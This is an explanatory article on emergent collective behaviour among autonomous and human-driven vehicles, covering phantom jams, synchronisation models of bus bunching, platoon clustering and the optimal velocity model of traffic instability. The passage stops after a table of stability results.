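# Emergent behaviour among autonomous vehicles: entrainment, phase transitions and why specifications miss them

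## What is emergent behaviour when the agents are vehicles?

Emergent behaviour in a group of vehicles is a group-wide pattern that arises because the vehicles react to one another, and that is not written into any single vehicle's rules. A traffic jam is a familiar example. Autonomous vehicles, in which software does the steering and braking, can produce such patterns as human drivers do. Traffic physicists, control engineers and computer scientists have studied these patterns for decades under various names.

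A simple example is a set of identical cars on a circular, single-lane road with no junctions. Each car follows the same safe rule, which is to stay a fixed number of seconds behind the car ahead and otherwise drive at the speed limit. A few cars can all drive at the limit, but a larger number spread out evenly and travel at the same lower speed until one slows slightly. The car behind reacts late and has to brake a little harder to restore its distance, the next brakes harder still, and eventually a car further back stops. Cars leave the front of the jam as the road clears while others join the rear, so the jam moves backwards around the circle even though every car only moves forwards. Every car has obeyed the rule, and nothing in the rule describes a jam. Physicists have produced the same effect with human drivers on a test track.

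### Describing a stream of vehicles

A following rule determines whether a car accelerates or brakes, based on what it can measure about the vehicle ahead, usually its distance and speed. Human drivers follow such a rule roughly, while adaptive cruise control (ACC) follows an exact one in software. ACC is a driver-assistance system that sets a car's speed from the gap to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's speed. The gap is the distance from the rear bumper of the vehicle ahead to the front bumper of the car following it. The headway is the distance between their front bumpers, and the time gap is the gap divided by the following car's speed. If both cars are 5 metres long and travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) with a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the gap is 45 metres and the headway is 50 metres.

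Density is the number of vehicles per kilometre of lane, and flow is the number that pass a point per hour. Flow equals density times speed. A headway of 50 metres gives a density of 20 cars per kilometre, so at 108 km/h the flow is 2,160 cars per hour.

The car-following rule determines how flow depends on density. If L is the length of a car, T the time gap and v the speed, the headway is L + vT. Below 20 cars per kilometre in this example, every car has more room than it needs and drives at the limit, so flow rises in proportion to density. Above that density, the available room sets the speed. At density ρ, each car has 1/ρ of road, its speed is (1/ρ − L)/T, and the flow is (1 − ρL)/T, which falls in a straight line as density grows. At 40 cars per kilometre, the gap has shrunk to 20 metres, the speed to 48 km/h and the flow to 1,920 cars per hour, which is lower than the flow at 20 cars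 per kilometre even though there are twice as many cars on the road. At 200 cars per kilometre, the bumpers touch and the flow is zero. (Real drivers stop a couple of metres apart, so real roads fill up sooner.) Traffic engineers call this curve the fundamental diagram.

The curve holds for traffic in which every car has the same gap and speed, but it doesn't determine whether that uniform state lasts. At 40 cars per kilometre, the same cars following the same rule can move around the circle in a steady flow at 48 km/h or form a jam with open road in front of it. An order parameter is a number that shows which collective state a system is in. The spread of speeds can serve as one here, since it is near zero in steady flow and large when some cars are stopped while others move.

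A trajectory is the exact position and speed of a vehicle, or of all vehicles, through time. If the cars on the circle are started twice, with one car half a metre further forward the second time, the jam may form in a different place and involve different cars. The trajectories then differ, but the spread of speeds is much the same. The spread is an ensemble property, meaning that it belongs to the group, or to the distribution of the group's possible runs, and a single vehicle cannot have one. This matters for specifications, which state precisely what a system must and must not do so that someone can check it, because a specification for one car typically covers properties of that car, such as its gap or braking distance.

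### Weak and strong emergence

Fromm's *Types and Forms of Emergence*, a classification for systems of many interacting agents, starts from the minimal standard that a property of a system is emergent if none of the system's basic elements has it. Pressure is emergent because a single gas particle has no pressure, but an average salary is not, because each person already has a salary. By this standard, a traffic jam is emergent and the average speed of a fleet is not. The standard is a little too broad for vehicles, though. It would count the spread of speeds among a thousand cars on a thousand empty roads, since no single car has a spread, even though the cars don't interact. An emergent pattern must therefore also come from interaction between the vehicles.

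Beyond this minimum, researchers distinguish weak from strong emergence. Behaviour is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the parts, but in practice only by simulating them. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, says in his slides *On Emergent Misbehavior* that no accurate description of such a system is simpler than the system itself. Fromm summarises the philosopher David Chalmers's version of strong emergence as behaviour that nobody could deduce, even in principle, from the laws governing the parts.

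Jams are weakly emergent, because a simulation that contains only the car-following rule and the starting positions will produce one. Each car in the simulation reacts only to the car in front, so the jam affects a driver only through that car. Jams can look strongly emergent because the cars make the jam and the jam then seems to limit how fast each car can go. Philosophers call this second influence downward causation, and Rushby treats it as a mark of strong emergence. Even so, nothing about traffic seems to need strong emergence in Chalmers's sense.

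Rushby suspects that emergence is "more glitter than substance". Traffic jams, one of his examples, look emergent to someone whose model of driving has no rule for heavy traffic. If the model includes the rule that faster cars cannot overtake slower ones and so must brake, it predicts ordinary congestion. More sophisticated models also predict phantom jams, which have no visible cause. On this view, a quality is emergent only relative to our current theories of how the parts produce the whole. Once we can explain it, it becomes what he calls resultant, a straightforward consequence of the parts, just as the load on a bridge follows from the weights of the cars on it.

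In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Hermann Kopetz, Andrea Bondavalli and colleagues instead wanted a definition that depends on the system and not on what the observer knows. They call a phenomenon emergent if explaining it takes concepts that do not exist in the world of the isolated parts. A phenomenon can therefore remain emergent after it has been explained. Deadlock, in which programs wait for one another forever, puzzled engineers until it was fully explained around 1970, but it is still emergent under this definition.

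Kopetz's reading is the more useful of the two for vehicles, because a jam still blocks the road even when physicists understand it perfectly, and it still cannot appear in a description of one car. But Rushby is right on the practical point that calling a pattern emergent does not put it beyond analysis, and jams in particular have turned out to be quite tractable.

Vehicles can interact without exchanging messages. Kopetz and colleagues distinguish messages between systems from stigmergic information flow, in which one system changes the physical environment and another later senses the change. Their example is a busy highway, where drivers learn most of what they need by watching how other vehicles move. Two autonomous cars from rival companies, with no data link between them, are coupled because each senses and responds to the other's braking. A designer who looks only at the communication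 channels will miss this coupling.

### Classes of misbehaviour

Computer scientists had the same difficulty with networks and operating systems. Mogul argued in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006) that unwanted emergent behaviour would become more common as software grew more complex and interconnected, and that engineers needed better tools to anticipate and diagnose it. He wanted a taxonomy as a first step. The six classes usually credited to him all have counterparts on the road.

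| Class | In a computer system | Among vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Thrashing | Overhead eats up the capacity meant for useful work | Cars keep changing lanes to escape a queue and slow the whole road |
| Unwanted synchronisation | Routers that should send updates at scattered times send them together | Cars with slightly different preferred speeds settle on one and block every lane |
| Unwanted oscillation | Load swings back and forth between two servers | A fleet swings between two routes; stop-and-go waves |
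| Deadlock | Programs wait for one another indefinitely | Four cars at an all-way stop each wait for another |
| Livelock | Programs keep reacting to one another and finish nothing | Two cars edge forward, both back off, and repeat |
| Phase change | A small rise in load tips a working system into collapse | Free flow tips into a jam at a critical density |

Two of these behaviours have names in physics. Entrainment is the process by which interacting vehicles with slightly different preferred speeds or rhythms come to share one. A phase transition is an abrupt change in the state of the whole system when a condition such as density passes a critical value. Strictly speaking, the change is sharp only in very large systems, and with twenty cars on a circle it is blurred.

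Deadlock is the clearest example of how correct parts can make a faulty whole. Kopetz and colleagues describe a seat-reservation system in which one type of program reserves access to the payment record and then the seat, while a second type reserves them in the opposite order. Either type can run indefinitely on its own. When both run together, eventually one program holds the payment record and waits for the seat while another holds the seat and waits for the payment record, so neither can continue. Vehicles at a junction compete for a patch of road in the same way. *Asynchronous Networks* (2017), a mathematical treatment of systems whose parts sometimes stop and wait, notes that if four cars reach a four-way stop at the same moment, the result is total deadlock, which no easy change to the logic removes.

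The same work defines deadlock and livelock mathematically as sets of states that trap the system. In a deadlock the set is a single point, so nothing moves; in a livelock it is a closed loop of states through which the system cycles. People who build robots classify these behaviours slightly differently. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) uses "livelock" for any continuous activity without progress, and "oscillation" for patterns that recur, including when resolving one deadlock causes another that leads back to the first. Two cars that repeatedly back off and try again in exactly the same way would fit both descriptions, so the classes are better treated as a checklist than as mutually exclusive categories.

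Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, a student's notes on Mogul's paper for a seminar at Brown University, objected that emergent behaviour in software is just a fancy name for bugs. Gomez argued that someone writes software with a view of the whole system, so a failure to foresee what it will do looks like ordinary bad design. Gomez accepted ants and drivers as safer examples of emergence, since each decides without knowing what the whole is doing. Autonomous vehicles fit that description rather well. One company may have a view of its own fleet, but nobody designs the mixture of makes, software versions and human drivers on a given road at a given time.

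Mogul distinguishes emergent behaviour from chaotic behaviour. Chaotic behaviour depends on small disturbances in the input, whereas emergent behaviour can settle into the same unexpected steady state from a broad range of inputs. A traffic jam has features of both. When and where it forms may depend on one driver tapping the brake, but if the road is crowded enough, some kind of jam will form anyway.

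### Wanted and unwanted patterns

Emergence can be useful. Kopetz and colleagues point out that people connect independent systems to get something that none of them offers alone. One of their examples is a set of computer clocks that regularly exchange readings, calculate a common time and correct themselves to it. Any single clock can fail, but the set keeps a common time with up to k faulty clocks, provided it has at least 3k + 1 clocks in total.

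Vehicles synchronise with one another much as clocks do. When cars in one lane travel at the same speed, they brake less and waste less fuel, but when cars in all the lanes do so, nobody behind them can pass.

Kopetz and colleagues classify emergent behaviour by whether it is helpful or harmful and whether the designers expected it. The dangerous kind is both harmful and unexpected. Engineering progress consists largely of learning to anticipate such behaviour, as happened with deadlock, which every computing student now learns to prevent. The classification is harder to apply to vehicles because the parties may disagree about what counts as harm. A fleet that reroutes smoothly round a blocked motorway is a success to its operator but a nuisance to residents of the side street it now uses.

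### Telling interaction from common cause

Many vehicles can do the same odd thing at the same time without the behaviour being emergent. Suppose a faulty map update marks an open street as closed, and two hundred driverless taxis avoid it. Each would avoid it even if it were the only car in the city. This is a common-cause failure, in which vehicles fail together because they share software, a service or a circumstance, not because they act on one another.

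Behaviour is emergent if a vehicle alone in the same circumstances would not do the same. The taxi with the bad map doesn't meet this test, because it would behave the same way alone. A car on the circular road does, since with the others gone it drives at the speed limit all day. The reservation programs also meet it, as each runs flawlessly by itself. The British National Infrastructure Commission's *emergent failure in infrastructure systems* makes a similar distinction for power, water and transport networks. It does not count the failure of one component as an emergent failure, even when it comes at the end of a long and complicated chain of causes.

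For this test, "the same circumstances" must mean the same road, weather, software and outside services, but without the other vehicles. If the circumstances included the stopped car ahead, a lone vehicle would stop too, and every jam would count as a common-cause failure. Outside services are the difficult case. Suppose a driverless taxi can't work out how to proceed and requests help from a human operator. One taxi alone gets an answer in seconds, but three hundred requesting help at once wait for half an hour in the middle of the street. They may be miles apart and never sense one another, but the long wait is a product of interaction because they are competing for the same operators.

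Real events often combine common cause and emergence, so it helps to ask separately how the trouble started and why it continued. In an industrial example from Kopetz and colleagues, a single serious fault in a plant sets off many alarms, each of which would have sounded without the others. The alarm messages slow the network down. Senders that receive no acknowledgement in time resend their messages, which slows the network further until it collapses into thrashing. The fault was the common cause of the alarms, and the collapse that followed was emergent. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) studies self-sustaining failures like this in distributed computer systems and attributes them to feedback loops that run through components that are each working correctly.

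The answer also determines where to look for a remedy. A test of one taxi can reveal the bad map because the fault is in that taxi, and correcting the map fixes the whole fleet. Testing cars one at a time will never show four of them stuck at a junction, which is one reason why, as Rushby argues, systems of verified components can still fail.

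## Why do vehicles with nearly equal speeds fall into step?

Vehicles can fall into step through rhythm locking or blocking, which look the same from the roadside. In rhythm locking, each vehicle adjusts its pace according to another's position, and the adjustments cancel the difference between their preferred speeds. In blocking, a faster vehicle cannot get past a slower one. Giving the vehicles room to pass distinguishes the two, because only blocked vehicles will then separate. Nearly equal speeds favour both, since a weak influence can cancel a small difference in speed, and a small difference also makes passing very slow.

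### Rhythm locking

Suppose two small driverless shuttles, A and B, circle the same loop and can overtake each other freely. An angle, or phase, gives each one's position on the loop. Its natural rate is the angle it would cover per second if it were alone. Let φ be the angle by which A leads B, and Δω the amount by which A's natural rate exceeds B's. If each shuttle adjusts its pace to the other's position, the simplest equation for the lead is

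dφ/dt = Δω − K sin φ

where K is the coupling strength, which measures how strongly the shuttles respond to each other. The term Δω carries A away from B, and K sin φ opposes it. The opposition is zero when the shuttles are level and greatest when A is a quarter of a loop ahead. Once A is more than half a loop ahead, it is really closing on B from behind, and the coupling speeds it up instead.

The shuttles lock when the lead stops changing, which requires sin φ = Δω/K. A sine always lies between −1 and 1, so this can happen only if |Δω| is at most K.

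Suppose K is 0.10 radians per second (rad/s) and, alone, shuttle A would circle at 0.54 rad/s and B at 0.46. Then Δω is 0.08, sin φ is 0.8, and the shuttles lock with A about 53 degrees ahead. If they respond equally strongly, A slows by 0.04 rad/s and B speeds up by 0.04, so both circle at 0.50. A lead of 127 degrees also has a sine of 0.8, but it is unstable because a slightly longer lead weakens the opposition. A then pulls further away until it comes round behind B, passes it and settles 53 degrees ahead. At 53 degrees, a longer lead strengthens the opposition, and a small disturbance shrinks to about a third of its size in 17 seconds.

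If Δω is 0.11 rad/s, just above K, the coupling slows A's drift ahead of B but cannot stop it. Adding up the time A spends at each angle gives 2π/√(Δω² − K²) for a slip, in which A gains one full lap on B. This is about 137 seconds, compared with 57 without coupling. For about 95 of those seconds, A is between 45 and 135 degrees ahead, where the coupling nearly balances the difference in rates, so someone who watched for a minute and a half could easily think the pair was locked. A's lead grows much faster through the remaining angles.

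| Δω (rad/s), with K = 0.10 | What the shuttles do | Time for A to gain a lap | The same without coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Lock with A 12 degrees ahead | Never | 314 s |
| 0.08 | Lock with A 53 degrees ahead | Never | 79 s |
| 0.101 | Drift, with long pauses | 443 s | 62 s |
| 0.11 | Drift, with shorter pauses | 137 s | 57 s |
| 0.20 | Drift almost freely | 36 s | 31 s |

These rates suit model vehicles on an indoor track. The angular speeds of full-size shuttles that take 12 and 18 minutes per lap differ by only about 0.003 rad/s. But the behaviour depends on the ratio of Δω to K, so if both are 28 times smaller, the angles stay the same and everything takes 28 times as long.

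### Bus bunching

The equation does not specify what makes one vehicle's pace depend on another's position. The known case on the road is bus bunching, in which buses that set out evenly spaced end up travelling together. *Bus bunching as a synchronisation phenomenon* (Saw, Chung and colleagues, 2018) attributes the coupling to waiting passengers. In its model, buses drive round a loop at their own natural rates, overtake freely and interact only at stops. A bus spends a time kΔt at each stop, where Δt is the time from the previous bus's departure to its own, and k is the rate at which people arrive at the stop divided by the rate at which they board. A bus that falls behind therefore has more passengers to pick up and falls further behind, while the bus after it has fewer and catches up.

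A short calculation gives the demand at which two buses lock. Suppose one takes 12 minutes to drive round a loop of 12 evenly spaced stops and the other takes 18, excluding time at stops. If they leave a stop together, the faster bus reaches the next one 30 seconds before the slower. They leave together again only if passengers are still boarding the faster bus when the slower one arrives. At the threshold, boarding finishes just as the slower bus arrives. The slower bus therefore never waits, and the pair returns to each stop every 18 minutes. The passengers who gather in those 18 minutes take 30 seconds to board, so the critical k is 30/1,080, or about 0.028. At two seconds per passenger, that is fifteen passengers per stop on each lap.

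For N buses with natural rates ω₁ > … > ω_N and M identical stops, the general formula for all of them to travel as one bunch is

k_c = (1/M) × the sum of (1 − ω_N/ωᵢ) over every bus except the slowest

With seven buses spread over the same range of rates, the threshold rises to 0.108. In simulations, buses began to lock together in smaller groups once k passed roughly the two-bus threshold, and more joined as demand grew.

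The coupling between buses is cruder than a sine function. It acts only at stops, mostly from the bus ahead to the one behind, and can only slow a bus down. A locked bunch therefore laps more slowly than even the slowest bus would without passengers. The buses can overtake throughout, so this is still rhythm locking rather than blocking.

Saw and colleagues compared the theory with position data from shuttle buses at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, recorded in the working week of 16–20 April 2018. Late one evening, when demand was too low for locking, two buses that began on opposite sides of the loop ended up together because the faster one caught the slower. At their average rates of 1.14 and 0.94 laps per thousand seconds, this takes about 42 minutes, after which the faster bus would pull away again. Chew, Saw and Pang (2019) note in *Stability of anti-bunched buses and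 local unidirectional Kuramoto oscillators* that some buses did stay together in the busy period, when the measured k was above the threshold for partial locking. A single snapshot of two buses nose to tail is therefore not enough to identify entrainment, since they could be locked together or one could be passing the other.

Buses with human drivers have different natural rates, but software could give every bus the same one. According to the formula, the threshold for bunching would then fall to zero, so even a handful of passengers would eventually make the buses bunch. But equal rates also make bunching easier to control. Chew and colleagues consider a rule under which a bus stops boarding when the bus behind gets too close, and leaves the remaining passengers for that bus. If all the buses have the same natural rate, the rule keeps them apart at any level of demand, provided it doesn't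 take effect too early. If the rates differ, the rule works when demand is high but fails when demand is low, because the faster bus then picks up too few passengers to hold it back.

### Many vehicles at once

The physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto extended the two-oscillator equation to any number of oscillators, each of which responds to all the others:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + (K/N) × the sum of sin(θⱼ − θᵢ) over all j

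Here θᵢ is the phase of oscillator i, and ωᵢ is its natural rate. With N = 2, subtracting one oscillator's equation from the other's gives the shuttle equation again.

The order parameter, r, measures how closely the group is in step. If each oscillator's phase is marked as a point on a circle of radius 1, r is the distance from the centre to the average position of the points. It is 0 when the points are spread evenly round the circle and 1 when they all coincide. The sum in Kuramoto's equation reduces to a single pull of strength Kr towards the average phase. Each oscillator therefore behaves like a shuttle whose partner is the group, and it locks if its natural rate is within Kr of the group's. Each oscillator that locks raises r, which strengthens the pull and brings more oscillators within range.

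In a very large group, this feedback starts only above a critical coupling. *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007) gives the threshold as K_c = 2/[πg(0)], where g(0) is the height of the distribution of natural rates at its centre. A tall, narrow distribution, in which most oscillators have almost the same rate, needs little coupling. *Hydrodynamic synchronization of flagellar oscillators* (2015), which applies the model to the beating tails of swimming cells, gives a bell-shaped example where K_c is twice the distribution's half-width at half its height. If that half-width is 0.02 rad/s, the threshold is 0.04. Above it, r equals √(1 − K_c/K), so r is 0.45 at K = 0.05 and 0.71 at K = 0.08. *Synchronization in complex networks* (2008) explains that oscillators with rates near the middle lock first, while the others keep drifting past them.

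The model applies poorly to a line of cars, because a car responds only to its neighbours, not to every vehicle on the road. *Critical phenomena in complex networks* states that no collective synchronisation occurs on an endless line whose members influence only those nearby. However, Chew and colleagues simulated rings of two to six oscillators, each responding only to the one immediately ahead, as a bus or a car on ACC does. Strong enough coupling locked the whole ring, and in most cases r jumped from near 0 to near 1. The simulations also showed that a ring of five or more can lock in an evenly spaced pattern, which is what a bus operator wants.

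### How long passing takes

On a motorway, where there are no laps or waiting passengers, cars usually stay together because slower ones block faster ones. The strength of this effect depends on how long it takes to pass.

Suppose a car pulls out 35 metres behind a slower one and pulls back in 35 metres ahead of it. If each car is 5 metres long, the faster car has to gain 80 metres. The time this takes is 80 metres divided by the difference in speed. If the slower car travels at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and the other is 5 metres per second faster, passing takes 16 seconds, during which the slower car covers 400 metres. If the difference is only 0.5 metres per second, passing takes 160 seconds and the slower car covers 4 kilometres.

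On a two-lane carriageway, the pair blocks both lanes for most of that time. A third car with a target speed of 30 metres per second gains 4.5 metres per second on the passing car, so it catches up within the 160 seconds if it starts less than 720 metres behind. With ten such cars per kilometre in the passing lane, about seven join the queue. The two cars in front may not be responding to each other at all, since each would drive at the same speed on an empty road, so only the queue behind them is emergent.

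Automated driving can easily produce speed differences of half a metre per second. Two cars with the same speed setting might differ by that much because of wheel size or calibration, and neither system would have a reason to accelerate briefly to finish the manoeuvre sooner.

### Clusters behind a slow vehicle

On a single lane without overtaking, every faster car eventually joins a queue behind a slower one. Traffic physicists call this moving queue a platoon or cluster. In *Kinetics of Clustering in Traffic Flows* (1994), Ben-Naim, Krapivsky and Redner calculated how fast clusters grow in a simple model where each car keeps its own speed until it catches the car or cluster ahead, then matches its speed.

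They measure speeds relative to the slowest car on the road. They assume that, for small v, the number of cars with relative speeds near v is proportional to v^μ, where μ describes how common very slow cars are. The share of cars slower than v is then proportional to v^(μ+1). A car of relative speed v collects the faster cars behind it until it catches a slower one, so its cluster eventually holds about 1/v^(μ+1) cars. After a time t, clusters are typically about vt apart, so the number of cars in each is proportional to vt. The two estimates of cluster size agree only if v falls as t^(−1/(μ+2)) and cluster size grows as t^((μ+1)/(μ+2)). If speeds are evenly distributed, μ is 0, and every fourfold increase in time doubles the size of the typical cluster and halves its relative speed.

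Vehicles with nearly equal speeds form the same clusters, but more slowly. The natural unit of time in the calculation is 1 divided by the product of density and the spread of speeds. With two cars per kilometre and speeds spread over 10 metres per second, that unit is 50 seconds. With a spread of 1 metre per second, it is 500 seconds, so the clusters take ten times as long to form.

Cars in this model have no length, so it applies only to sparse traffic. Krug and Ferrari (1996) studied another model, in which particles hop along a line of cells at individual rates and cannot overtake. According to Helbing's review *Traffic and Related Self-Driven Many-Particle Systems*, they found a sharp phase transition between two states. At low density, every particle ends up queuing behind the slowest. Above a critical density, the particles have so little room that they all move more slowly than their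 own rates would allow, and the differences between those rates stop mattering. *Driven Diffusive Systems with Disorder* describes the change in terms of the gap in front of the slowest car. In the queuing state, this gap takes up a fixed fraction of the road, however long the road is, while in the crowded state it is no larger than an ordinary gap.

A more realistic car-following rule gives the same growth law. Ramana and Jabari (2021), in *Power laws and phase transitions in heterogenous car following with reaction times*, simulated cars on a ring road up to 100 kilometres long. Preferred speeds ranged from 60 to 80 km/h, and drivers differed in how closely they followed and how quickly they reacted. At low density, the cars gathered into one platoon behind the slowest. The largest gap grew as t^(2/3) and the average excess speed fell as t^(−1/3), as the 1994 theory predicts for that distribution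 of speeds. Above about 49 vehicles per kilometre, stop-and-go waves prevented a single platoon from forming.

Ramana and Jabari had earlier run the model without reaction times, a case they liken to automated driving. The stop-and-go waves disappeared, but the giant platoon still formed and persisted to a somewhat higher density. Real automated cars do have delays, so this is a limiting case, but it shows that a spread of preferred speeds and a lack of room to pass are enough to cause clustering, even without slow human reactions.

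### Traffic that moves like a solid block

Platoons on real roads stay limited in size, which Helbing suggests is probably because drivers occasionally manage to change lanes. In Helbing and Huberman's *Coherent Moving States in Highway Traffic* (1998), a second lane reduces platooning only up to a point.

Helbing and Huberman simulated a circular, one-way, 10-kilometre road with two lanes. Cars 5 metres long with a top speed of about 125 km/h made up 97.5 per cent of the traffic. The rest were lorries 7.5 metres long with a top speed of about 90 km/h. The program divided the road into cells of 2.5 metres and moved every vehicle once per simulated second. In each step, a vehicle's speed shifted most of the way towards the safe speed for the distance ahead. The vehicle then changed lanes if it could go faster in the other lane and the vehicle behind it there had enough room. Finally, its speed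 dropped by one cell per second with probability p, which represented the unevenness of human driving and was 0.05 in the main runs. Helbing and Huberman discarded the first simulated hour and analysed the next four.

At low density, cars passed lorries without slowing down, and travel times formed two separate peaks, one for each type of vehicle. With more traffic, some cars failed to find a gap in time and had to slow to the lorry's speed. Pulling out was then harder because vehicles in the other lane were much faster, and some cars stayed behind lorries for a long time. At about 21.5 vehicles per kilometre of lane, the average speed of the cars dropped almost to that of the lorries, which were still travelling close to their maximum speed. Between 21.5 and about 24 vehicles per kilometre, the whole stream moved like a solid block. At 22 vehicles per kilometre, the road held 440 vehicles,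 so about 11 lorries set the pace for more than 400 cars.

The number of lane changes fell almost tenfold in the solid block because a much smaller proportion of desired changes succeeded. Drivers still had reason to change lanes, even though both lanes moved at the same speed. Helbing and Huberman counted how often a vehicle could have gone faster in the other lane, and that number stayed high.

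Vehicles fall into step because of a feedback loop. Near the critical density, the safe distances between vehicles take up almost the whole road, and a car needs a gap of about twice the safe distance to change lanes. Gaps that large appear only if speeds vary a good deal. When cars get stuck behind lorries, speeds become more uniform and large gaps become rarer, so more cars get stuck. If a disturbance opens a large gap, a car from the other lane soon fills it and restores the block. The lanes keep each other in this condition, although each may look like an independent single-lane road.

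Above 24 vehicles per kilometre, vehicles no longer have enough room to keep a safe distance at the lorries' speed. They slow down, and stop-and-go traffic sets in. This makes the gaps uneven again, which allows some overtaking and breaks up the block.

The result held when drivers cut in more or less boldly, and a larger share of lorries only made the block form at a lower density. Increasing the random fluctuation, p, made the transition more gradual. At a p of about 0.3 the transition disappeared, because uneven driving kept opening gaps large enough for overtaking. Wide variation in the vehicles' own characteristics had a similar effect. Helbing and Huberman expected the transition to occur in other traffic models too, though perhaps less sharply in models without cells.

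They then looked for the block on the A9, a Dutch motorway with two lanes in each direction, using records of individual vehicles from 14 consecutive days. The difference between the average speeds of cars and lorries was smallest at about 25 vehicles per kilometre of lane, close to the density in the simulation. The relative variation in car speeds and a measure of how fast vehicles were closing on those ahead also reached a minimum there. The minimum was shallower than in the main simulation, and setting p to about 0.15 reproduced it better.

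This is reasonably good evidence that cars and lorries approach a common speed in that range. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker, because the tenfold fall in lane changes comes from the simulation, while the A9 comparison covers speeds and spacing. Dutch rules also differ from the simulated ones, which let vehicles overtake on either side.

### Vehicles that pull each other to one speed

In all these cases of blocking, the slowest vehicle sets the common speed because vehicles affect only those behind them. Gershenson, in *Self-organizing Traffic Control* (2003), simulated driving agents that also respond to those behind them. The agents were discs with radii of 0.5 to 1.5 metres on a circular road 100 metres long and 9 metres wide. Each had its own cruising speed of 2 to 4 metres per second and could detect others within 30 metres.

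Gershenson tested five strategies. In the one he calls flocking1, each agent steered and accelerated away from the average position of its neighbours. When a fast agent came up behind a slow one, the slow one sped up to get away and the fast one held back. All the agents therefore tended towards one speed, and none passed another. When there were only two agents, their common speed was closer to the faster one's preference, so the pair went faster on average than single agents did. Blocking cannot produce this result, since a blocked car has no effect on the car in front.

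Small changes to the rule gave quite different patterns. Two "selfish" agents, each programmed to pass whichever agent was ahead, ended up side by side at the maximum speed of 5 metres per second, because each attempt to pass set off another. Two "minority" agents, which moved to the emptier side of the road, kept their own cruising speeds. At 40 agents per 100 metres, the rule hardly affected the average speed because the agents were mainly avoiding collisions.

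Gershenson's agents are very different from production cars, and conventional ACC has only half of the flocking1 interaction, because a car slows for the one ahead but doesn't speed up for the one behind. A group of cars with conventional ACC should therefore settle at the speed of its slowest member. Control software that also responded to traffic behind, perhaps to avoid being hit from the rear, could entrain the cars at a speed between those of the slowest and the fastest.

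### Evidence for automated vehicles

The road data from Singapore and the Netherlands concern human drivers, so the case for entrainment among automated vehicles depends on models. It is plausible because software can give a whole fleet the same preferred speed and hold it more steadily than a person does, and both changes favour a common speed. Steadier driving corresponds to a smaller p in Helbing and Huberman's simulation. But these changes could also weaken the effect, since vehicles with exactly the same preferred speed never catch each other and so cannot form a block behind a slower one.

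Road data would show rhythm locking only if they ruled out simpler explanations. A dozen automated cars travelling at exactly 100 km/h may all be obeying the same speed limit, and robotaxis lined up behind a stopped van are blocked. Researchers would need to know what speed each vehicle would choose alone, then observe that it keeps to a different speed near others even when it has room to pass. Such data may be easier to get from automated cars than from human drivers, because the preferred speed is an explicit setting in the software.

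### When a common speed is desirable

Helbing and Huberman wanted traffic to move like a solid block, which reduces speed differences and lane changes, both main sources of motorway accidents. Traffic flow is also highest in this state, with each lane carrying more than 2,000 vehicles an hour at 24 vehicles per kilometre and nearly 90 km/h. They proposed supporting this state with variable speed limits, restrictions on lane changes or automatic vehicle control. European rules, which keep lorries mainly in one lane, seemed less efficient to them because car drivers avoid that lane, which can reduce the road's effective capacity by up to 25 per cent.

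This delays individual drivers. At 125 km/h on an empty road, a car covers 10 kilometres in 4 minutes 48 seconds, but at the lorries' 90 km/h it needs 6 minutes 40 seconds. On a crowded road the delay may be worthwhile, because the alternative is probably a jam. On a nearly empty road, two automated cars side by side at almost the same speed delay everyone behind them just as much without improving flow.

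The block also leaves little margin. Density increases by only 12 per cent from 21.5 to 24 vehicles per kilometre, and flow peaks at the upper end of that range, right next to the density at which stop-and-go traffic begins.

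## Why does flowing traffic jam suddenly at a certain density?

Small disturbances in traffic die out below a critical density and grow above it. The threshold exists because cars adjust their speed late. On a nearly empty road the delay does little harm, since losing a few metres of headway hardly changes a car's safe speed. On a busier road the same loss requires a much lower speed, so each car can end up braking harder than the one ahead, as happened on the circular road.

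### The optimal velocity model

Japanese physicists put this into a simple equation in the 1990s. In their optimal velocity model, each car has a target speed V(h), which depends only on its headway h. It accelerates in proportion to the difference between that target and its actual speed v:

acceleration = a[V(h) − v]

The constant a measures how quickly the car responds. If a is 2 per second, a car travelling 1 metre per second below its target accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. Its response time, 1/a, is half a second.

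Identical cars spaced evenly round a ring all have the same target speed, so they can travel at that speed indefinitely. *On the Controversy around Daganzo's Requiem for and Aw-Rascle's Resurrection* (2008) sets out how to find what happens if the spacing is slightly uneven. Suppose a car's headway is y metres too long and its speed is u metres per second too high. Let f stand for V′(h), the slope of V, which is the change in target speed per metre of headway. Then

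du/dt = a(fy − u)

dy/dt = (u of the car ahead) − u

Any uneven pattern is a sum of waves running round the ring, so it is enough to follow one wave. In a wave that spans m cars, each car is out of step with the next by an angle θ = 2π/m. If the wave changes with time as e^(λt), the two equations combine into

λ² + aλ = af(e^(iθ) − 1)

where i is the square root of −1. The real part of λ is the rate at which the wave grows. For a wave many cars long, θ is small, e^(iθ) − 1 is close to iθ − θ²/2, and the solution is

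growth rate ≈ (f/a)(f − a/2)θ²

This is positive when f exceeds a/2. Shorter waves grow only when the slope exceeds a/(1 + cos θ), which is steeper, so the longest waves become unstable first. On a long ring, uniform flow is unstable whenever V′(h) exceeds a/2.

If cars keep a fixed time gap T, their headway is their length plus vT. The slope of V is then 1/T, so by this criterion uniform flow is unstable if the response time is longer than T/2. With a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the limit on response time is 0.75 seconds.

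Drivers probably don't keep the same time gap at every speed, and an S-shaped curve is a common choice for V. Take

V(h) = 15[tanh((h − 25)/10) + tanh(2.5)] metres per second

with a = 2 per second. The target speed is zero at zero headway and levels off just below 30 metres per second. The slope is 1.5/cosh²((h − 25)/10), which peaks at 1.5 per second when the headway is 25 metres. It exceeds a/2, which is 1 per second, for headways between 18.4 and 31.6 metres, or densities between about 32 and 54 cars per kilometre.

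| Cars per km | Headway (m) | Speed in uniform flow (km/h) | Flow (cars per hour) | Slope V′ (per second) | Uniform flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 107 | 2,130 | 0.04 | Stable |
| 30 | 33.3 | 90 | 2,700 | 0.80 | Stable |
| 40 | 25 | 53 | 2,130 | 1.50 | Unstable |
| 50 | 20 | 28 | 1,420 | 1.18 | Unstable |
| 60 | 16.7 | 16 | 990 | 0.80 | Stable |

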